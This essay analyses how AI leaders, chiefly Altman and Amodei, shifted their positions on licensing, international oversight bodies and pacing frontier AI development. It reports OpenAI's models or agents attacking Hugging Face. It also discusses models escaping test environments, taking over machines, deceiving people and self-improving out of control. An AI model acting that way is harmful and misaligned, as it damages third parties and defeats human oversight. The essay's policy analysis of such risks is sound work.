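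Six days later, Altman went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It opened with the possibility that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Because of the possible existential risk, the three thought the world would probably need an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" with authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a system and dictate how securely they kept it.

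"Governance of superintelligence" proposed setting up the international agency in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the requirements the agency might later impose, and individual countries would then make them law. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide other questions, such as what an AI may say.

They did not specify the threshold, which could be based on computing power or capability. Inspectors can estimate computing power from chips and electricity use, which they suggested tracking. This is the closest AI equivalent to counting uranium. Capability is harder to measure, because somebody has to build and test a model before anyone knows that it has crossed the threshold.

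They also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new organization's backing, to limit the growth of AI capability "to a certain rate per year". The industry adopted the word "pacing" for this three years later. The limit and the inspections together put the proposal at level 3. They rejected level 4, writing that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

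The post was also narrower than Altman's answers to Graham. Altman had agreed to licensing for "these tools you're creating," which a senator could reasonably have taken to include OpenAI's existing products. The post opposed licenses or audits for models below the threshold and described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies, so its scheme would have exempted the tools OpenAI was then selling.

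The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* noted that the post echoed what Altman had written eight years earlier, and raised the possibility that it was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Altman had warned that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and he was now trying to build it. The post argued that the benefits would be enormous and that somebody would build it anyway.

### The turn against prior approval

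Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, with Donald Trump back in office. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, opened by attacking European regulation and former President Joe Biden's order on AI. Altman put his script aside and talked about learning to program during the internet boom. His opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), praised American innovation, asked for investment in data centers and energy, and agreed with Cruz about Europe ("I don't want to live in Europe either"), but did not mention any danger from AI.

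His answers to senators showed a bigger change. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that Altman, who had endorsed licensing in the Senate two years earlier, now said that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous". When senators asked about the more modest idea of having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He did want "sensible regulation", as long as it "does not slow us down".

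It is unclear exactly what Altman thought would be disastrous. Lima-Strong's summary has him objecting to any requirement that developers vet their own systems before release. That would be a more extreme position than opposing government approval, because self-vetting is a much weaker rule than one that lets an official refuse permission. Tech Brew and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, understood him to mean government approval. This reading is more likely, and even it directly contradicts his 2023 position, because a license to release a model is a form of prior approval.

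Altman could have reconciled the two positions by saying, for example, that he still favored licenses for superintelligence but that no existing model came close to the threshold. Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing contains no such explanation. One guess in thezvi's post was that he was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The timing supports this, since his message moved in the same direction as the committee's. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described a largely friendly audience at a hearing about winning the race against China. The state of the technology doesn't explain the change well, because models had improved a great deal since 2023, which by the logic of his own threshold was a reason for more oversight.

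### The international body comes back

In April 2026 Altman compared a new set of OpenAI policy ideas to the New Deal. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics thought the document read like a Silicon Valley thought experiment. On May 13, hours before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, OpenAI again compared AI governance to nuclear governance. The company would support a US-led global governance body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that this was a chance to "build something up globally". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) added that such an organization could resemble the IAEA, which sets safety standards and includes China.

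On June 8 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went beyond asking for standards, writing in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), "We have long believed there should ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading AI projects. They wrote that one of its purposes should be to let the world slow frontier development when needed, and argued that commercial and national competition would otherwise be hard to escape. "Long" is fair if it means since 2023. Altman had not proposed an international organization in 2015, and he did not mention one in his opening statement in 2025.

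In the same document, OpenAI commits to building an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and said they would need that help to make enough progress on alignment. They were planning to speed up the research that might make a slowdown necessary. The plan makes sense only if the organization exists before the acceleration becomes uncontrollable, and they gave no date for establishing it. Semafor noted that the statement coincided with OpenAI's filing to sell shares to the public.

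Altman next proposed a looser arrangement, "a US-led international forum", in the Financial Times after AI executives met leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

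The passage Lehane quotes describes a level 2 arrangement that rewards members with access to AI. The agency proposed in 2023 would have had authority over "any effort" above the threshold, including one in a country that did not want the reward. A country whose companies can train their own frontier models, as China's can, has less reason to accept the forum's terms.

### Slower, but not stopped

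OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. He then told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. He had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In August, *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) described the company as slowing its frontier work because of safety concerns.

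In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Fortune (2026) summarized it as arguing that the risks were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready. He called for "extreme caution". Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

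OpenAI turned this into policy on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to advocate "compatible international approaches" to matters including "when and how development should slow or stop". He accepted that this might mean slower progress in model capabilities. He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening yet, and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely. He also wanted mandatory domestic rules for the handful of companies with the most capable models, covering common tests, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents.

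The international part is harder to place on the scale. Lehane wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" that would determine when a developer had to slow down. That would be level 3 if countries could check on each other, but he didn't mention an inspectorate. "Compatible" approaches could mean that each country runs similar tests on its own companies and trusts the results that other countries report, which would be level 2 at most.

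Three days later Amodei published his own plan for a slowdown, and Altman backed it the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman called one of its proposals, to let independent evaluators work inside each company, a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do it too. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. His promise is still voluntary, though it is fairly easy to check whether the evaluators have been given this access.

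Like Amodei, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Measures such as monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) would slow it down. He thought pacing was well worth the significant costs of these measures.

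If such measures stretched the time a company needs to develop a model from four months to five, it would produce 12 models in five years instead of 15, which is still very fast. The slowdown would also be difficult to verify, because only the company knows how long the work would have taken without the extra precautions. The yearly cap on capability growth that Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023 would at least have given outsiders a figure to check, if anyone had found a good way to measure capability.

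### Which changes are reversals?

Altman's position has changed most clearly on licensing. He asked for it in 2023 and called prior approval disastrous in 2025, and he doesn't seem to have explained the contradiction. OpenAI then moved back toward oversight, starting with *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which would make a federal testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American institution for frontier safety. By July 2026 Lehane wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, so that it could prevent harm and not just assign blame afterward. That is much more than Altman would accept in 2025, when he thought the country didn't even need federal standards. But Lehane doesn't ask in either of his two posts for a license that an agency can refuse or take away, so the company has not returned to the 2023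 position.

Lehane explained part of this second change, writing that OpenAI was now supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before, "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This acknowledged change applies to those bills, not to what Altman told the Senate in 2025.

Altman has also changed how much weight he gives to international competition. In 2015 he thought American companies could handle some regulation. In 2025 he urged senators not to let rules slow American companies down in the race with China. By September 2026 he was saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The last two positions are logically compatible, because someone can oppose both bad rules and reckless development, but they suggest very different priorities. The July attack is the most plausible reason for the change, given how he described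 its effect on him.

Altman's position on an international AI body has changed in emphasis. He and OpenAI supported one in 2023 and again in 2026, though his 2025 opening statement didn't mention it. The powers they proposed for it have changed. The 2023 agency could enter a company, inspect its systems and restrict their use, whereas the 2026 proposals range from an organization that could coordinate a slowdown to a forum that sets standards for willing members. Saying that OpenAI wanted "an IAEA for AI" in 2026 is therefore unclear without specifying which powers the company had in mind.

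These statements don't show whether Altman now thinks extinction is more or less likely than he did in 2015. None of them gives a probability. He has not withdrawn the 2015 warning in any of them, but he has not repeated it as plainly either. The June 2026 document refers to "catastrophic risk", which is a looser term.

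## How did Dario Amodei go from calling a slowdown untenable to proposing one?

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and runs it. In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing AI development untenable. On September 12 he published a plan to slow it. In between, he changed his mind about what a slowdown would achieve and how it could work, but his views on China hardly changed.

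### Asking for disclosure

Amodei argued for regulation before the Senate in July 2023, but he and Anthropic asked for fairly little of it over the next two years. He explained in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people, or misbehave in ways that "could even threaten humanity itself". But he didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so he feared that an early law would create pointless work and miss the real risks.

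Part of his evidence came from Anthropic's own safety policy. He wrote that a company that commits to a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its effort on items that turn out to matter little, and then find that the list left out some of the biggest risks. A statute is harder to rewrite than a company's policy. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's 2024 attempt to legislate on catastrophic risks, and wrote two public letters about it. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It also backed export controls on advanced chips, which limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

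### The January essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He also criticized doomerism, his term for both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

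Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He then named AI companies as the next tier of risk, because they control large data centers and some can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. But he still thought slowing down was fundamentally unworkable. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, his reason was that autocracies would carry on without restraint if democracies slowed down.

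Quartz reported that Amodei instead wanted incremental regulation that would buy time without halting progress. He thought careless overreach would provoke a backlash and produce "safety theater". He also wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party.

Amodei's objection to slowing down was about feasibility, and it gave no reason to think a slower pace would be useless if everyone kept to it. The objection would be much weaker if democracies could slow down without losing their lead, or if China slowed down too.

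### Two positions in June

Anthropic moved first, publishing "When AI builds itself", a report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, on June 4. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the report arguably the company's most important news in a busy few weeks. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed that the leading laboratories create a mechanism for slowing or pausing the training of frontier models together. The extra time would go to alignment research and would let institutions adapt. Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less. Its research institute planned to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss the options.

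In his policy essay, published the same month, Amodei cites that report in a footnote but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks. He now wanted a system like the one American regulators use for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse a release.

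This went well beyond what Altman had accepted in 2025, but it covered the release of models, not the speed of development. Amodei thought AI systems might one day resemble nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and that governments might then need harsher measures. For now, he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

Abroad, he wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and deny adversaries access to the supply chain. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Among its members, the coalition is level 2 on the scale, since they would share tests and standards. China could join on these terms, but its present government would be very unlikely to accept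 them.

The coalition follows from how much power Amodei thinks AI will give countries. He suggested that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anyone who believes this will be reluctant to give up even a few months' lead.

### What changed over the summer

In the September essay, Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

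These are good reasons to want a slowdown, but neither removes the obstacle he described in January. The incident did not make China more likely to slow down, and faster progress, if anything, makes falling a few months behind a bigger disadvantage.

Amodei limited the size of his proposed slowdown so that Chinese projects would not pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that under the plan, democracies can slow only by as much as the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This slowdown is smaller than the one Amodei ruled out in January, so his two essays conflict less than their headlines suggest. He still acknowledged changing his position, writing that over the previous few months he had "become convinced" that investment in preventing risks was not enough.

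Amodei maintained that the pause some people wanted in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, he wrote, so studying them to prevent misalignment would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" for researchers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

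That argument is persuasive about alignment research, since it is hard to study deception in a system that can barely deceive. But the signers of the 2023 letter also wanted new regulators, liability rules and a pause that outsiders could verify, and none of those depended on having better models to study. In June 2026 Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act and worried that policymakers' early efforts were at least a year behind the technology. By his own account, then, governments would have benefited from starting earlier. His best reply is that they would have written the wrong rules in 2023, as he feared at the time. That reply would apply to detailed safety requirements, but much less to setting up an agency or working out how to verify a pause.

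His test also implies that the right time to slow down will always come when the danger is already near and the companies have the most money at stake, because he considers extra time useful only once models are capable enough to show dangerous behavior.

### Evaluators, companies and governments

The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order. He calls them embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination.

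Amodei suggested that some of the embedded evaluators could come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They would have much the same access as employees, and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. The company could remove legally sensitive material, customers' private data and core trade secrets from their reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, according to 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese account of the plan.

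Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right about the voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic could break a promise and accept the embarrassment of an evaluator reporting it. Amodei also called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, so he seems to see the voluntary arrangement as a beginning. Puel noted that no laboratory had previously committed to unilateral measures of this kind, but still called them modest.

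In a CBS interview broadcast on September 13, the interviewer asked Amodei, who had compared the evaluators to food inspectors, whether inspectors could keep up with such a fast-changing technology. According to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he answered that the evaluators could also tell companies how fast they were able to go, which could help set an upper limit on the pace. This would tie the speed of development to the speed of oversight, which he says is the purpose of pacing. It would also give a company that wants to move faster a reason to prefer quicker and shallower checks, so who hires and pays the evaluators would matter a great deal.

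Democratic coordination means that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. One form would be a series of checkpoints. For example, if a model can break out of most of the isolated environments in which companies test software, its developer would have to show that the model won't readily escape, take over large numbers of machines or carry out real attacks before building anything more capable. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how quickly they let AI do their research.

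Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He would prefer the government to impose the rules on every frontier company, which would also bind any rival that refused to join.

### Four possible deals with China

Global coordination is the vaguest step and the only one that needs an agreement between rival states. Amodei graded the possible deals by difficulty. The feasibility ratings in the table follow 新智元's account, and the levels come from the five-step scale. The last column lists what each side would need to find out about the other.

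| Possible deal | How feasible Amodei thinks it is | Level | What each side would need to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as biological weapons | The most realistic | 2 | That the other side's developers and agencies respect the ban |
| Common tests for cyber and biological risks before release | Harder | 2 | That every new frontier model takes the tests |
| A worldwide speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Just on the edge of what may be possible | 3 | How much AI is contributing to research inside each company |
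| A large slowdown by all frontier companies, perhaps with temporary halts in training | Close to unrealistic in the near term | 3 | That nobody is training a large model in secret |

The speed limit is the most important of these, because it addresses the danger that made him change his mind. The obvious precedent is from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers they had for long-range missiles. They remained enemies, and each kept enough weapons to destroy the other. They could accept the limit because each could photograph the other's launch sites from space and count them.

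The comparison supports Amodei's point that rivals who distrust each other can limit an arms race without first disarming or becoming friends. But satellites can count missile silos, which are large and stay in place, and AI progress has no comparable unit to count. Governments could count chips or computing power, but better training methods would undermine a limit based on either, including the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 1972 agreement had a similar weakness. It limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile. The problem would be worse with AI because the AI systems themselves would be looking for better training methods.

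Cheating on an AI agreement would also bring a bigger advantage than cheating on a missile treaty. Secretly adding ten missiles to a thousand increases a country's force by 1%. But if Amodei is right about how fast AI self-improvement could become, a country that secretly allowed it for a few months might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed.

A required waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one would be easier to check than a limit on progress, because an evaluator inside the company could record both dates. This is probably the best version of the missile analogy, but China would have to admit inspectors to its laboratories, and the United States would have to admit them to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Laboratories in both countries are unlikely to welcome inspectors because they worry so much about the theft of their methods.

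### Can he want both a lead and a deal?

In the September essay, Amodei also demanded that Washington tighten controls on China by keeping powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country and acting against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry rejected the proposal within two days. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that he had told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China".

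Amodei wants the lead partly because he fears what China would do with it. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he argued that projects associated with the Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American companies are avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In a policy statement on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic conceded that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, but argued that they lack computing power and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls.

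The lead also matters to the plan for a more practical reason. It limits how much time American companies can gain by slowing down while China keeps going at full speed. Suppose they are six months ahead, in line with the guess by Scher and colleagues. If they halve their pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. In that year they make six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained them six months. If they cut their pace by only a tenth, the lead lasts five years, but the total gain is still six months.

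Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a six-month lead is not enough. China also has to slow down, voluntarily or not. Suppose export controls cut China's pace to 80% of the full American rate, and American companies then slow to 70%. The six-month lead would shrink by a tenth of a month each month and last 60 months. American companies would make 42 months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain a year and a half. (These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure progress this precisely.) Export controls and a deal with Beijing therefore serve the same purpose, and it isn't contradictory to want both.

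Amodei's proposal may still be self-defeating. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. But a threat works best when the other side can escape it by agreeing. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during the talks, which takes away the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return. His June essay did offer shared chips to members of the coalition, but they would have to give up AI-powered repression, among other conditions. Beijing would probably see that as a demand to change its political system.

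Distrust makes matters worse, and it extends beyond governments. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu admitted that he found the arms race "cruel" and had joined it because everyone else was racing. Amodei describes almost exactly the same pressure on American companies, but Liu wants cheap and open access to frontier models, which is close to the opposite of what export controls are meant to achieve.

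Bauschard objects that Amodei worries about AI systems escaping human control when he discusses safety, but assumes they will obey whichever government owns them when he discusses China. Amodei can reply that he is describing two possible futures, and the passage about drones does begin with the case in which China avoids the alignment risks. Still, the objection has some force, because the more likely it is that nobody can control these systems, the less a Chinese lead would benefit China, and the weaker the case for limiting a slowdown to the length of the American lead. Bauschard also fears that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it is running out of time and push it to act first, perhaps against Taiwan.

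Amodei returned to the subject of China in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes his answer: the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the fear of falling behind against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the chip controls. This is a good answer to Americans who think that any slowdown would let China win the race, but it does less to explain why China would sign a deal.

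### The November sequel

On November 30, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei published a second that moved from the general plan to American law. He wanted legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first two develop what he had asked for in June. The other three would give legal force to ideas from September, including the evaluators, which begins to answer Karpf.

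In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also wrote that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it has complied with every rule. These positions would work against Anthropic's interests, because a single national standard with a shield against lawsuits would be far more convenient for a large AI company.

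If a company produced two much stronger models a year, the 60- to 90-day waits under the legal speed limit would add up to four to six months. That is nearly all of a six-month lead, though the company would lose much less of its lead than that because its staff and older models would keep working during the waits. Anthropic has promised its own 14-day wait, and Parekh reported that it also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay is the company's most concrete step to slow down, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much later the finished model will arrive.

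Amodei continued to reject a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and he thinks careful developers can make AI safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe. In the CBS interview he had also opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. He said a total ban would mean losing medical breakthroughs, which he found unacceptable. His father died of hepatitis C a few years before a drug appeared that cures about 95% of cases.

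Amodei's position has changed since January, but only in part. He now thinks a slower pace would be useful, because researchers can learn from current models how to make later ones safe, and feasible, as long as it uses up no more than the American lead. He still supports export controls and an American lead, and he still opposes a halt. What he wrote about China in the November essay is very similar to what he wrote in the January one, apart from the proposal to negotiate.

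Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%, but in November he said the right choices can make the risks "very small". The two statements are consistent if the first estimates what is likely to happen and the second describes what could happen if companies and governments behaved well. Most of the 10–25% would then reflect his doubt that they will.

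Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, thinks Amodei asserts that careful work can make AI safe without offering much of an argument for it. He also objects to what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the front of the industry so that competitors will copy its safety practices. Staying in front also pushes competitors to build more capable models sooner. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that his strategy still works to some extent, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. This makes it harder to justify staying in front. If Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, it could slow down more than it has promised and still do much of the good that Amodei founded it to do.

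## What have Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman said?

Two other rivals, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, joined Altman in backing Amodei's plan on the day it appeared. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Musk had been warning about AI for twelve years by then, and Hassabis had wanted international bodies to deal with it since 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010 and is now at Microsoft, has worried more about whether anyone can contain a technology once it spreads.

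### Musk's warnings and his own AI company

In October 2014 Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". He thought AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and he was starting to favor regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level. In July 2017 he repeated the warning at a meeting of US state governors. He argued that governments usually regulate an industry after years of accidents and complaints, which would be too late for AI. He asked for a domestic agency that would study the technology before writing rules for it, but did not call for an agreement between states.

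Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 while he was setting up xAI. When he introduced the company that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. Instead, he would build an AI that was as curious as possible about the universe, because he thought it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. This is a weak basis for safety, because an AI could find people interesting without giving them any say in what happens to them, as a biologist can with mice.

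Musk still wanted outside supervision. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, he called for an independent referee who could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm, which is close to what Amodei proposed three years later. In March 2024 he put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20%, without giving a time limit, and added that the good outcomes probably outweighed the bad ones. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill.

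By 2026 Musk was mostly talking about catching up. In July he conceded that Anthropic led the industry, saying "I was clearly wrong", Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. On September 14, two days after endorsing a slower pace, he said xAI's forthcoming Grok 5 might surpass every existing model. Asked how close an earlier version, Grok 4.8, would come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, he replied that Grok 5 would be the version to reach it, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

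Ten months earlier Musk had given Grok 5 only about a 10% chance of reaching AGI, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In April xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion weights, compared with 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8. On November 10 he called Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and said that Grok 5 should overtake it, perhaps within two or three months.

One defense of this record is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, a person who fears it may do more good by building a careful version than by staying out. This makes the founding of xAI consistent with the pause letter, because Musk said he would have preferred the pause. But it justifies xAI only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and if the benefit of that extra care outweighs any harm from speeding up the race.

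The defense has become harder to believe since the summer. Musk hopes to overtake a company run by the man he had just called right about safety. 新智元 also reported, citing a SpaceX filing, that the data center where xAI trains Grok 5 supplies Anthropic with computing power, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. So Musk is either helping a company he thinks is reckless or already behind a competitor he thinks is careful. He could answer that renting out chips is ordinary business, or that no single company should lead. In August he gave a reason why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of it.

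Musk can support pacing and still want to catch up, since a company that trails the leaders doesn't advance the frontier. That stops being true once Grok 5 passes them, as he forecasts it will. Musk also made no promise when he endorsed Amodei, whereas Altman committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators. President Trump rejected pacing within days, and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) noted on September 17 that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since. Musk's view of the danger seems fairly stable, but the remedy he spends his time on has changed from early regulation to winning the AI race.

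### Legg's range and Hassabis's reasons

Legg warned of the danger earlier than Musk and much more specifically, giving both an event and a time limit. In a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, when DeepMind was about a year old, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. That range is wide enough to support almost any policy, since someone who believed 5% might accept the risk for the sake of curing diseases, but hardly anyone would accept 50%.

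Legg and Hassabis both signed the one-sentence extinction warning in 2023. Hassabis later said he had thought long and hard about it and would have liked another sentence on AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk. He said the risk was above zero but that he had no idea of the percentage or the timescale, and he called himself a cautious optimist. Saying the risk is above zero is a much weaker claim than even the low end of Legg's range.

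He had refused to sign the pause letter two months earlier. He thought a six-month halt would not help because only the signers would stop and nobody would monitor them. The whole world would have to pause, including China. He also thought a long moratorium could backfire. If companies stopped training new models for ten years while chips and data centers kept improving, far more people would be able to build a dangerous system when the moratorium ended. The present race at least has only a few leading competitors, who know each other.

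This is a good argument against a pause that restricts training but not hardware. It is weaker against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would also require advanced chips to be kept in monitored facilities.

### A climate panel, a laboratory and an inspectorate

In an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, a week before the British summit, Hassabis suggested instead that governments could begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They could then add an equivalent of the physics laboratory CERN for research on AI safety, and perhaps one day a body to audit AI systems, similar to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that Altman also took as a model. He said the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

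Hundreds of scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and government representatives approve the summary of each major report line by line. This makes it awkward for governments to dispute the science, although the panel can't tell them what to do about it. An account of the evidence that rival states accept is the part that would transfer to AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* already attempts to provide one.

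The IPCC's pace would be too slow for AI, because a full round of its assessments takes five years or more. Even the AI report, which comes out far more often, was out of date by the summer of 2026 because its evidence ended seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere for themselves, whereas the companies that make frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them.

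The member states of CERN, near Geneva, share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them would readily pay for alone, contributing roughly in proportion to their national income. An AI laboratory could pool computing power and researchers in the same way. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. If an AI laboratory published a method for building a more capable model, it would help everyone else build one too. It would also have to compete with companies seeking to profit from the same research, which CERN did not.

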